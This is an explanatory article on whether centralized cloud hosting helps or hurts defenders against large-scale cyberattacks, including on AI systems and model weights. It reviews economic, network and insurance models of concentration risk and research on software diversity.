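# Does centralized cloud hosting favor defenders when AI systems are attacked at scale?

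## What centralized hosting is and what it would mean for it to favor defenders

Cloud hosting means renting computing power and storage from a company that runs its own data centers. The company, called the cloud provider, buys, houses and repairs the machines, and the customer reaches them over the internet and pays for what it uses. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the world's three largest providers. Hosting is centralized in the sense that these few companies run machines for many businesses and governments that would otherwise each have to run their own.

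When a provider improves its defenses, it therefore protects all of these organizations at once, but its failure can also harm them all. Security researchers disagree about which effect matters more. AI matters here because attackers and defenders both use it, and because most of the leading AI systems run in these providers' data centers.

### How cloud hosting works

In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then led the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, described cloud computing as "really just a fancy name for someone else's computer". Maurer and Hinck (2020) quote the remark in *Cloud Security*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and explain how customers share that computer. A program called the hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like its own computer. Two customers, or tenants, may use the same server at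 the same time, separated only by software. Sharing keeps the price down because the provider can move idle capacity from one tenant to another. It also means that a flaw in the hypervisor can affect every tenant on every server that runs it.

Providers spread out their data centers so that one accident does not stop everything. A region is a cluster of data centers in one area, and AWS (2024) builds each of its regions from at least three availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, up to about 100 kilometers from the region's other zones, so a flood or power cut should take out only one zone. AWS also updates the zones of a region at different times, so that a fault in an update should be noticed in one zone before the update reaches the next. Regions are more separate than zones. Data stored in one region is not in any other unless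 the customer copies it there, so customers are mostly responsible for preparing for the loss of a region.

The control plane, the provider's administrative machinery, cuts across these boundaries. It checks identities, creates and deletes virtual machines, and changes settings and software. The data plane does the work customers pay for, such as running a program or returning a stored file. AWS considers control planes more likely to fail because they are more complicated, and it designs its services so that virtual machines already running will keep running when the control plane is down. But several of the most important control planes, including those for identity, account management and internet addresses, each sit in a single region, often US-East-1, according to AWS guidance cited in BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*. Customers in Frankfurt or Tokyo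 depend on them too. The identity system issues tenants' credentials, so an intruder who captured it could in principle act as any tenant. That access would be limited to one group of regions, because AWS keeps separate identity systems for its ordinary, Chinese and US government regions, and credentials from one group do not work in another.

A cloud provider handles only part of a customer's security. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud, and the division depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system and applications and configure its firewall. A customer who rents storage or a database leaves the operating system to AWS and manages only the data, encryption options and access permissions. The provider can therefore fix a flaw for everyone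 at once only in the layers it runs. A firm that rents a virtual machine and never updates it can be nearly as exposed as a firm that neglects a server on its own premises.

### Where AI fits in

An AI developer needs a host to train its model, serve it and store its weights. Training means computing the weights, the numbers that make up the model, from a lot of data. Serving means running many copies of the model to answer users' requests, and the weights have to be on the machines that do this.

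Some leading developers use their own company's hardware, and others rent. The research organization Epoch AI estimates who uses the world's AI chips. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer company that specializes in AI computing. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, runs its own data centers and rents part of their capacity to others, including Anthropic and Google. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Over that year it divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving a product with around a billion users. Ownership of AI chips is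 more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Weights deserve separate treatment because a thief needs to succeed only once. Whoever copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's consent or knowledge, and no later patch can undo the theft. RAND, a research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states. As long as a hosted model's weights stay secret, its developer can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download it.

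### The market and the alternatives

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined share of 61% was close to that of earlier years, which was 63% a year before, 62% in 2024 and 61% in 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It barely changed while the market grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter.

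Below them, SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, with 3% and 2%. Their arrival spreads the risk less than the ranking suggests, because Anthropic runs on rented machines, some of them SpaceX's. A business that builds on an Anthropic model therefore depends on both Anthropic and the provider whose machines run the model.

Organizations still have a real choice. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by Roy Illsley, an analyst at Omdia, that cloud services ran 36% of computing workloads in 2025, the same share as machines on organizations' own premises. The options come down to these:

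- **Self-hosting.** The organization runs its own machines and must patch and guard them itself. If it wants a capable AI model on those machines it will usually have to take an open-weight one.
- **One provider.** The organization puts everything with a single company, gains whatever that company's security is worth, and shares its failures.
- **Several providers.** The organization either divides its work among providers or keeps full copies with more than one.

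An organization that uses several providers can divide its work among them, which limits how much any one failure can take away. It can also keep copies with more than one provider, which lets it carry on when one goes down but gives a thief more places to look for the same data. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that Anthropic, for example, has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Few customers could buy on that scale, however. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes multi-billion-dollar commitments that could squeeze the company's margins if demand slows. Smaller customers have to weigh the cost of running everything twice against the risk of an outage.

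### What "favoring defenders" means

Centralized hosting favors defenders if the same organizations, facing the same attackers, suffer less harm when they rent from a large provider than they would if they hosted their own systems or spread their work across many hosts. Even a provider that suffers breaches every year may still be the better choice.

Whether centralized hosting favors defenders depends on the harm. Theft means copying something secret, such as customer records or model weights. An outage means losing a service that people rely on, whether because of an attacker, a bad update or, in wartime, a missile. Misuse means using a working system for a harmful purpose, as when a criminal has a hosted AI model write malicious software. There is no reason to expect one arrangement to be best against all three. For example, a hospital that keeps its records on one machine, disconnected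 from every network, is well protected against theft but could lose access to them all if that machine fails.

Whether centralized hosting favors defenders also depends on what one measures. The breach rate is the share of customers whom attackers breach in a given period. The worst-case loss is the damage from the most harmful single event that could plausibly happen. An invented example shows how one can improve while the other worsens. Suppose that a thousand firms run their own servers, and that each has a 5% chance of a breach in any year, independently of the others. About 50 firms suffer a breach each year, but no single break-in affects more than one. If all thousand move to one provider, each firm's own chance falls to 1%, but there is also a 1-in-500 chance each year that an intruder captures the control plane and with it everybody's data. The average number of victims drops to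 about 12 a year, but the worst single event now affects a thousand firms instead of one.

The better arrangement in that example depends on whose risk is considered. A single firm is better off moving, since that cuts its own risk by three quarters. An insurer that covers all thousand firms, or a government whose hospitals and banks are among them, might reasonably prefer 50 small losses every year to a rare year in which all of them are hit at once. For misuse, the closest equivalent to a breach rate is how often attempts succeed, because the victim is often someone other than the customer.

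### Positions in the debate

Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University who has twice worked on the subject in the White House, argues in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021) that attackers have the upper hand across the internet as a whole. A single effort can reach many victims, as when one intrusion at SolarWinds, a software maker, directly affected 18,000 companies. Most defenders spend money to protect only one organization. Healey's remedy is defense with leverage, in which each dollar defeats hundreds, thousands or millions of the attackers' dollars. Examples include Windows Update and end-to-end encryption. Healey does not argue for cloud providers specifically, but a provider that fixes the hypervisor beneath all its tenants fits the description well.

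Maurer and Hinck argue that the cloud addresses an old problem and creates a new one. The old problem is that most organizations cannot protect themselves. Very few can match the security teams of the large providers, so most are better off handing the job to them. Maurer and Hinck compare this to keeping gold in Fort Knox, where the American government guards it with an army, an image they borrow from the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain. The new problem is systemic risk, which they illustrate with Goldfinger, the James Bond villain who goes after Fort Knox because everything is in it. They cite a 2018 estimate that an outage of three to six days at a major provider could cost up to $15 billion. In 2020, they still regarded a devastating breach of a provider as hypothetical.

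Others argue that concentration is itself the danger. In 2003 a group of security practitioners, including Dan Geer, warned that the dominance of Microsoft's operating system had created a monoculture, in which nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. They argued that the worms NIMDA and Slammer had spread so quickly because the software on the next machine was so predictable. Healey, who recounts the report, adds that in simulations cascading failures became far more likely once 43% of machines shared a single exploitable flaw. Geer later argued that "only monocultures enable Internet-scale failure; all other failures are merely local tragedies," and has since developed a mathematical version of the argument with Eric Jardine and Eireann Leverett. AWS's 26% share is below the 43% threshold, but the threshold applies to machines with the same flaw, and several providers may run the same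 vulnerable software.

Both camps can cite Windows as evidence. Its uniformity let the worms spread, but it also lets Microsoft repair many machines with one update. The camps disagree partly about whether the repair usually arrives and takes effect before the attack does. They also disagree about the alternative to centralization. The invented example assumed that a thousand firms hosting their own systems would be independent, but they are not if they all run the same software. In late 2021, a flaw in log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, affected hundreds of millions of devices belonging to many separate owners. Leverage also doesn't require a single center. Healey counts it as a gain for defenders that the internet has grown from two main exchange points to more than 1,100, because attackers have a harder time disrupting all of it.

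Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds that scholars lean toward the view that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace generally, but have not reached a consensus. They disagree partly because the offense-defense balance can mean several things, including the cost of attack relative to defense, the damage done, and the incentive to strike first. Lohn collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage, nine for a defensive one, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, and asked how AI might alter each.

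CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published the study, gives no single answer on whether AI will help offense or defense. It expects AI to make the digital world larger and more complex, which gives defenders more to protect, though AI may also cut the number of network connections they have to monitor. AI could do the security work that now overwhelms defenders. They could gain more from AI than attackers do if it does that work reliably and they keep up with the faster discovery of new flaws, because they can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. CSET considers this far from guaranteed. It gives two warnings that apply directly to hosting. AI components may gather too much information or control into a few high-risk targets, and an organization that removes its manual controls may find it harder to keep going during an attack.

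## Mathematical models of attacks on one large target or many small ones

The invented example of the thousand firms gave each firm a fixed chance of a breach, regardless of what attackers preferred. Real attackers choose their targets, and a provider that holds a thousand firms' data is worth more of their time than any single firm. Economists and security researchers have built models to estimate how much this extra attention offsets a provider's better security. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the models are more useful for showing which quantities determine the answer than for forecasting how often breaches will happen.

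### Repeated attempts on a hub

Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, treat cyber risk as the product of threat (the chance that somebody attacks an organization), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and impact (the damage if it does). They argue that concentration changes all three.

A provider's market share affects the threat it faces because attackers go where the reward is. For years they wrote malware for Windows and largely ignored the Mac, and Geer and colleagues attribute much of this to market share rather than to better security at Apple. One formal model they cite implies that the Mac was not worth attacking until it had at least a sixth of the market. Customers of a small supplier may therefore be somewhat safer because attackers overlook it. By that crude measure, none of the three largest cloud providers can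 expect to be overlooked, since each has roughly a sixth of its market or more.

The effect on vulnerability runs both ways. A large specialist is usually better at stopping any one attack. Antivirus companies, for example, see new malicious software sooner when they have more users, and in one older test their products stopped 62% of it at first exposure and up to another 16.5% within a month. But attempts add up. If a defender fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

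1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A hub that fails once in a thousand attempts and faces a thousand of them has a 63% chance of a breach (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A small site that fails once in twenty attempts and faces ten has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Each attempt on the hub is fifty times less likely to succeed, but the hub is still more likely to suffer a breach. If the thousand attempts were instead spread evenly over a hundred such small sites, about 40 would suffer a breach, whereas one breach of a hub hosting all hundred could expose them together.

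Geer and colleagues use the formula to work out when a small firm should hand its security to a large provider. In their example, the provider stops 99.9% of attempts and the firm stops 75%. If each faces a single attack, the firm gains 24.9 percentage points of security by moving. The two are equally likely to stop every attack when the provider faces about 287 attempts for each attempt on the firm (ln 0.75 divided by ln 0.999). Above that ratio, the firm does better alone. For the 5% site and the 0.1% hub, the break-even ratio is about 51, and the hub in that example faces a hundred times as many attempts as the site.

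In the limiting case, attackers ignore small firms altogether, so a firm is always safer staying small and unnoticed. Few firms can rely on being ignored, because much intrusion is opportunistic, as Geer and colleagues acknowledge. A program that scans the whole internet for a known flaw reaches small sites as readily as large ones.

The arithmetic also treats attempts as independent, but attempts in real attack traffic are not. Geer and colleagues mention that the US Department of Defense receives 36 million potentially malicious emails a day. If defenses failed against 0.1% of them, 36,000 would succeed every day, which no organization could withstand for long. Most of the 36 million are probably near copies of one another, and a filter that stops one copy stops the rest. The formula should therefore count only distinct attempts. If the hub's thousand attempts are ten methods tried a hundred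 times each, and a method that fails once always fails, the chance of a breach is 1% instead of 63%.

Defenders also learn from the attacks they stop. Suppose the hub's failure rate halves after every hundred attempts. The first hundred attempts then produce 0.1 successes on average, the next hundred 0.05, and so on, so the expected total never passes 0.2 and the chance of a breach levels off at about 18%. This learning favors a large provider, because it sees more attempts than anyone else and can apply each lesson to every customer, while a small site that sees ten attempts a year learns little from them.

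However, an attacker who fails will usually change something before trying again, and the target also changes as its owner installs new software and hires new staff. AI tools that make it easy to vary each attempt would make the attempts more independent, moving the result back toward the 63%.

Geer and colleagues point out that the same multiplication can work for the defender when an intruder must get past several barriers. If three barriers each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through, which is the hub's rate in the example. A fourth such barrier lowers the rate to one in ten thousand and cuts the chance of a breach over a thousand attempts from 63% to under 10%. This requires the barriers to fail independently, and researchers who work on software diversity study whether different systems do.

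Many attacks on a cloud provider target a single tenant, through a stolen password or a virtual machine that the tenant never patched, and harm only that tenant if they succeed. The hub's thousand attempts should therefore include only attacks on the layers that all tenants share, such as the hypervisor and the control plane. These attacks are presumably fewer, and the attackers more skilled.

Size can also slow a defender down. Geer and colleagues use data on 300 enterprises. Firms with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 47 days longer than firms with 500 or fewer to patch half of the flaws that nobody had yet exploited, and 157 days longer to patch three quarters. The larger firms were also slower to patch flaws that attackers were already using, though every firm patched those faster than unexploited ones. This evidence counts less against cloud providers, because it concerns companies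 with thousands of miscellaneous machines to maintain, and a provider that updates one hypervisor across its fleet has a different job. If anything, the figures are a reason for a large company to hand over some of its patching to a provider.

Geer and colleagues have stronger evidence about impact. In the incident data they cite, the median cost was $77,200 for an incident confined to one organization and $999,500 for one that spread to several. At the 95th percentile, the costs were $16 million and $417 million. There were about eight downstream victims for each organization where an incident began, so the median cost rose faster than the number of victims. Large organizations were more often the source of these incidents, and smaller ones were more often the downstream victims. These are costs per incident, so we can't tell which kind costs more in total without knowing how often each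 occurs.

### An attacker who weighs cost against reward

In the repeated-attempt formula the number of attacks is simply given. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), in *Efficient Cyber Risk*, let the attacker decide how hard to try. Their paper is about financial platforms, which hold clients' assets or data for a fee, but the model fits any host that guards something worth stealing. The chance that an attack succeeds is

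1 − exp(−a/S),

where a is the attacker's effort and S is the platform's total security. More effort always helps the attacker, but each further unit helps less. This is nearly the repeated-attempt formula over again. For small p, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is close to 1 − exp(−pn), so effort stands in for the number of attempts and 1/S for the failure rate.

Let R be what the attacker gains from a success. The expected profit is R(1 − exp(−a/S)) − a. The attacker adds effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when

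(R/S) exp(−a/S) = 1, or a = S ln(R/S).

Substituting this effort into the first formula turns exp(−a/S) into S/R, so the probability of a breach is 1 − S/R when the prize R is larger than the security S. When R is smaller than S, even the first unit of effort returns less than the attacker puts in, so the attacker does not attack the platform.

In this model, the probability of a breach depends only on the ratio of security to the target's value. If both double, the attacker doubles the effort too, and the probability stays the same. Pooling many customers with one host therefore lowers their breach rate only if security per unit of value rises.

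Suppose, for example, that ten sites each hold assets worth 10 and each have security of 2. Each site has an 80% chance of a breach. If they merge and simply add up their security, the hub has a prize of 100 and security of 20, and its chance of a breach is also 80%. The average loss is unchanged at 80, but now either everything goes or nothing does. Suppose instead that the hub spends the money better, perhaps because it needs to write each patch only once, and reaches security of 40. Holding those levels of security fixed, the comparison comes out like this:

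| | One hub (R = 100, S = 40) | Ten sites (R = 10, S = 2 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given customer suffers a breach | 60% | 80% |
| Expected loss | 60 | 80 |
| Chance of losing at least 80 | 60% | 68% |
| Chance of losing at least 90 | 60% | 38% |
| Chance of losing everything | 60% | 11% |

The hub has a lower breach rate and a lower expected loss than the ten sites, and it is less likely to lose 80 or more. It does worse only at the very top of the range, where its chance of losing everything is more than five times theirs. To match the sites' 11% chance of total loss, the hub would need security of about 89, more than four times the sites' combined security. The 11% assumes that the ten break-ins are independent. If all ten sites ran the same software and one flaw opened all of them, their chance of total loss would be 80%, higher than the hub's.

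In the full model, Brolley and colleagues also let platforms choose how much to spend on security and clients choose what fee to pay for it. A breached platform loses only its fee, while the client may lose the assets. The client's harm grows with the square of the amount stolen. They compare a single platform with two competing ones, which the hacker attacks separately. The second platform may start with weaker security than the first.

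The platforms prefer to merge because competition holds fees down, so a single platform earns at least as much as the two would together. It also spends more on security than the two combined. It suffers fewer breaches than the pair in a large market, or in any market where the second platform starts with half the first one's security or less. In smaller markets with two well-matched platforms, the pair suffers fewer breaches.

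Clients are still at least as well off with two platforms in every case that Brolley and colleagues consider. As the market in their formulas grows very large, the single platform's chance of a breach approaches 1/2 and each competitor's approaches 2/3. The chance that both competitors are breached is then 4/9, slightly less than the single platform's chance, and each holds only half of the assets. Because harm grows with the square of the loss, the expected harm from theft is a third lower with two platforms, even though breaches are more common. Lower fees account for about half of the clients' total gain, and the reduction in harm accounts for the rest.

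Brolley and colleagues conclude that governments should be wary of security arguments for consolidation. They suggest that a regulator could break up a single platform and set a minimum security level for its successors, which would lower clients' fees without increasing breaches. They extend the warning to rivals that share a security system, since an attacker who defeats it gets everything it protects.

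The warning deserves some weight, but the model's quantities do not. Whenever the single platform faces any attacks, the formula sets its fee above 100% of the value the client entrusts to it. The client still pays because the model makes large thefts very painful for the client and doesn't allow it to opt out. Brolley and colleagues also did not test the model's predictions, including the prediction that large markets with one dominant platform have fewer security incidents.

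The argument is also hard to apply to cloud hosting. Clients in the model gain by dividing their assets between two platforms, because a thief who breaks into one gets only half. But a developer who runs an AI model at two providers usually has to put all the weights at each, which makes the number of copies a security concern in itself.

### Protecting the center of a network

A cloud provider resembles the center of a star, a network in which every site connects to one hub and to nothing else. *Attack, defence and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a designer who lays out a network and distributes limited defenses across it. An adversary sees the layout and the defenses, decides where to attack, and can spread from captured sites to their neighbors. Goyal and Vigier find that in a wide variety of circumstances the designer does best by building a star and putting every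 defensive resource at its hub.

*Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) describes a model in which a units of attack defeat d units of defense at a site with probability aᵞ/(aᵞ + dᵞ), where γ sets how much superior numbers matter. The loser's units disappear. If the attacker wins, the surviving units can move on to the next defended site, and undefended sites fall to any attacker who can reach them. The value of the network rises more than proportionally with the number of sites still connected, as it does for a telephone system. The theorem covers connected networks with a large number of sites, and it requires the attacker's resources to be a whole multiple of the defender's.

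In one example, the adversary and the defender each have four units, and the network has twelve sites. If the network is a star, the adversary takes four outer sites and then attacks the hub, where it meets all four defenders with even odds. Either eight sites survive or none do. If the network instead has two linked hubs, each with two defenders and five outer sites, the adversary takes two outer sites around each hub and then attacks both hubs, again with even odds. There is a 25% chance that both hubs hold and eight sites survive, and a 25% chance that both fall. In the remaining 50% of cases, one hub falls, and the adversary goes through it to attack the other in a second even fight. With two hubs, then, there is a 50% chance that no sites survive, a 25% chance that four do and a 25% chance that eight do. Both networks have a 50% chance of losing everything, but the star keeps four sites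 on average and the two hubs keep three. The second hub adds no safety here because the adversary can reach it through the first.

The link between the hubs causes the damage. Without it, if the adversary still divides its forces evenly, the chance of losing everything falls to 25% and the average number of surviving sites rises to four, the same as for the star. Whether that is better than the star depends on how one values partial survival. If value is the square of the number of connected sites, eight sites together are worth 64 and two separate groups of four are worth 32 in total, so Goyal and Vigier's designer has good reason to gamble on keeping everything. For the clients in Brolley and colleagues' model, by contrast, one large loss is worse than two half as big. The two models differ on concentration partly because of this assumption. Goyal and Vigier's version suits a communications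 network, whose purpose is to connect everyone. Brolley and colleagues' version seems closer for a country's hospitals, which can cover for one another as long as some are working. Goyal and Vigier also identify conditions under which several hubs, or several unconnected networks, do better than a star.

The result also requires a hub that can be defended. In Hoyer and de Jaegher's model, the star is the worst possible choice against an attacker who removes sites, because the designer cannot protect any of them. Even where protection is possible, it may cost too much. Dziubiński and colleagues describe a version without contagion, in which the designer pays for each link and each defended site. With twelve sites and an attacker who can remove two, the designer protects a hub only if doing so costs less than seven additional links. Otherwise, it is cheaper to defend nothing and add links until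 no two removals can split the network.

Who pays for the defense also matters. In a model by Cerdeiro and coauthors that the same survey covers, each site decides whether to buy its own protection. On a star network, either every site buys protection or none does, even when it would be best for only the hub to have it. A cloud provider avoids some of this problem because it collects fees from everyone and spends them at the center, but only for the layers it runs.

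Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, agrees that the star with a protected center is the most secure connected network but finds that it is seldom the best one for the defender. In this model a site's value is the number of links it has, and the two sides move at the same time, so the attacker doesn't know which sites are protected. A star of ten sites has nine links, the fewest that can connect them, so it has the lowest total value of any connected network of that size. Unless links are expensive, the defender prefers a denser network. When defenses are scarce, this is often a "maxi-core", which has a fully connected core and a sparse edge. A maxi-core looks more like several large providers with customers attached to each than like one provider for all. However, the attacker captures only one site, so the model leaves out the spread from hub to hub that made linked hubs a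 bad choice in the earlier example.

### How insurers model the loss of a provider

Insurers also model concentration among cloud providers, because they rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated and a provider's failure would bring thousands of claims at once. Their models deal with outages more than theft.

Lloyd's (2017), the London insurance market, published a scenario in which activists slip a malicious change into a hypervisor to draw attention to the environmental damage done by business, and many customers' servers fail. In *Cloud Down* (2018), Lloyd's and the modeling firm AIR Worldwide estimated the cost of losing a whole provider to causes ranging from hacking to lightning, bombing and human error. The announcement, *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* (2018), put the cost to American businesses at $15 billion if a leading provider went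 down for at least three days, the same figure that Maurer and Hinck cite. The analysis covered 12.4 million organizations.

Reports of the study give different ranges. Insurance Journal (2018) reports total losses of $5.3 billion to $19 billion for an outage of three to six days at one of the top three providers, with insurance paying $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion. SecureWorld reports a 95% confidence range of $11 billion to $19 billion for a three-day outage, with a midpoint of $15 billion and insured losses of about $3 billion. Businesses outside the Fortune 1,000 would bear 63% of the total because they depend more on the cloud. In both reports, insurance covers only a small part of the losses.

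The scenario described in eWeek's *Cloud Outage Could Cause $19 Billion in Losses, Lloyd's Estimates* has the provider failing in every region of the world at the same time, which the separation of regions should prevent. But it counts only losses in the United States. The cloud market has also more than doubled since 2023, so the same outage would presumably cost more now.

The estimate assumes the outage happens and excludes what the same businesses would lose if they ran their own machines. Divided among all 12.4 million organizations, $15 billion is about $1,200 each. If such an outage happened once a decade, the average cost would be about $120 per organization a year. A small firm that saves more than that by having fewer failures of its own would be right to stay with the provider. An insurer, as in the example of the thousand firms, has more reason to worry about the single event.

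Lopez and Nkameni's *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (July 2026) models this difference with two regimes. In the standard regime, outages hit policyholders more or less separately, so the insurer can rely on averages. In the stressed regime, everyone who uses a given provider loses service together. A portfolio that looks diversified in the standard regime can therefore be badly exposed in the stressed one.

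Lopez and Nkameni start by modeling a single outage. The customer loses a full day's business each day until its backup plan starts, then a reduced amount until the provider restores service, and then an amount that falls steadily to zero as the customer recovers. Suppose an outage lasts five days, the backup starts after two days and cuts the daily loss to 40%, and recovery takes two more days. The customer then loses the equivalent of 3.6 full days of business, compared with six without a backup. The two researchers borrow several inputs from the 2018 Lloyd's study, including a 20% chance that a customer has no backup plan that works in time. The harm from a central failure therefore depends in good part on the customer's own preparation.

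They then choose how much exposure the insurer should have to each provider. If w lists the exposures, the insurer minimizes

½ w′Σw + λ m′w,

subject to a target for expected loss, which in the model also sets the premiums and hence the profit. The first term is half the variance of losses in the standard regime. In the second, m is the loss per unit of exposure when a provider fails for everyone, and λ is the weight the insurer gives to such failures.

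Lopez and Nkameni test this on an artificial portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized firms and five providers whose chances of an interruption in a year range from 22% to 81%. The insurer's best portfolio is uneven, and in most versions the largest share goes to the provider with the 81% chance, because frequent claims justify higher premiums. As the insurer demands more profit, some of the other providers drop out. The insurer's best portfolio is therefore a poor guide to how an economy should spread its computing.

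The stressed term also encourages diversification less than its name suggests, because it adds up the losses from each provider's failure. If a failure costs the same per unit of exposure at every provider, the sum is the same whether the insurer's exposure is all to one provider or divided among five. In that case, only the variance term encourages diversification. An insurer worried about the single worst event would do better to limit the largest loss from any one provider's failure.

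Lopez and Nkameni describe their inputs as scenario assumptions because reliable data on large cloud failures are scarce. They also assume that interruptions at different providers are somewhat correlated. For example, two of the five providers both have an interruption in 16% of years, about twice as often as they would if their interruptions were independent.

In a model by Asensio, Bouveret and Harris of the European Securities and Markets Authority, moving financial firms to the cloud makes the whole system more resilient only if the providers are significantly more resilient than the firms were. Equal reliability is not enough if outages do more harm when they hit many firms at once. Suppose an hour's outage does five times as much harm to each firm when its competitors and suppliers are down too, because nobody can step in. A shared provider then has to be down for less than a fifth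 as many hours as the firms' own systems were for the move to reduce total harm.

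## Research on whether diverse systems fail separately

Several results in the models depend on failures being independent. Ten separate sites have only an 11% chance of all being lost if no single flaw compromises every one, and a second barrier helps only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether real systems fail independently. The best-known public argument about this question concerned Microsoft.

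### The dispute over Microsoft

In a 2003 report, Geer and other practitioners called Windows a dangerous monoculture, and the report met resistance at once. According to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, they presented it at a meeting of a trade group that had been critical of Microsoft, and one analyst told companies that diversifying was the wrong lesson.

Geer restated the case that year in *Monoculture*, a magazine column. Geer argued that only two kinds of event threaten a whole nation. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as the GPS satellites or an airport's approach radar. The owner can deal with that risk by paying for layered defenses and spare copies. The other is cascade failure, in which each captured computer attacks the next, as happened with the worms of that year. The only remedy Geer saw for cascade failure was a variety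 of platforms.

Cloud hosting moves some risk from Geer's second category, cascades, to his first, unique assets. When firms rent from a provider that patches their server software, a cascade among them becomes less likely, and more of the danger lies in the provider's control plane, which its owner can afford to guard. Geer's argument therefore applies more strongly to uniform machines that nobody maintains than to a well-defended hub, although attackers will also try harder to breach a hub because of the economics of hubs.

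Dave Aucsmith, whose reply appeared beside Geer's column, objected that diversity costs money. An airline standardizes its fleet to save on purchase and maintenance, even though one design defect could then ground every plane.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, still regards monocultures as dangerous but finds three weaknesses in the argument against them. First, computers that run the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes expertise, and one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Third, real diversity requires hundreds of varieties, so "two is little better than one". He adds that a mixed network may even be less secure, because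 an attacker can enter through any of its parts.

That last objection holds for some measures of loss but not others. Suppose each of two operating systems has a 10% chance a year of a flaw that lets attackers capture every machine running it. An organization that uses only one has a 10% chance of losing everything. If the flaws are unrelated, an organization that runs half its machines on each has a 19% chance of losing at least half of them, but only a 1% chance of losing them all. The expected loss is the same. The mixed network is easier for a spy who needs only one way in, but it is also much better for a hospital that must keep some machines running, provided the two systems really do fail separately and an intruder in one half cannot cross to the other.

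### Randomizing each copy

In 2007 the US Air Force was moving its desktop computers to a single set of nearly identical software, and its chief information officer's staff wanted to know the risks. Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008) reported the findings of an expert workshop on the question in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. They sort attacks by the mistake each one exploits. Configuration attacks use errors in a machine's setup, technology attacks use errors in the software itself, and trust attacks use a bad assumption about which other machines are safe to deal with.

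A monoculture helps against configuration attacks, because experts can design one careful setup and copy it everywhere. In a varied network, somewhere a machine is almost certain to be wrong. If a thousand machines each have a 1% chance of a configuration mistake, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. Against technology attacks a monoculture does harm, since one flaw fits every machine. Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform software and to add automated diversity, which makes each copy differ internally while it does the same job. The most common form works like this:

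1. A programming error lets an attacker overwrite part of a program's memory, including the address of the instruction that the program will run next.
2. The attacker replaces that address with the location of some code that serves the attack. If every copy of the program has the same layout, the same location works on every machine.
3. Randomization changes the layout. When the program starts, the operating system puts its parts at random positions and corrects the program's own references to them, so that it behaves exactly as before.
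4. The attacker's address now points to the wrong place. The program typically runs two to four meaningless instructions and crashes.

Randomization makes an attack unlikely to succeed on any one machine. With 65,536 possible positions, for example, a single attempt on each of a million machines would capture about 15 and crash nearly all the rest. Crashing instead of being captured is a poor trade for a system that has to stay up, such as military command and control.

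Randomization also leaves gaps. A crash can leave behind a copy of the program's memory that reveals the secret layout. The methods available in 2008 did not protect programs written in interpreted languages, which another program reads and carries out. Randomization doesn't fix logic errors, because it deliberately preserves what the program does. A login page that accepts the wrong password will accept it in every copy. Attackers can still use stolen passwords, bad settings and misplaced trust between machines as effectively as before.

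Birman and Schneider think diversity can backfire in trust attacks. When machines in a group trust one another, each additional kind of machine gives attackers another way into the whole group, as Schneider argues about mixed networks. They also advised caution about putting many servers on one hypervisor, which cloud hosting depends on. Their advice rests on expert judgment. They had no data on which class of attack was most common, and they knew of no principled way to compare a uniform network with a diverse one.

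### Programs that different people write separately

Randomization varies only the layout of a program. N-version programming creates more thorough diversity by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and using the majority's output. It works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

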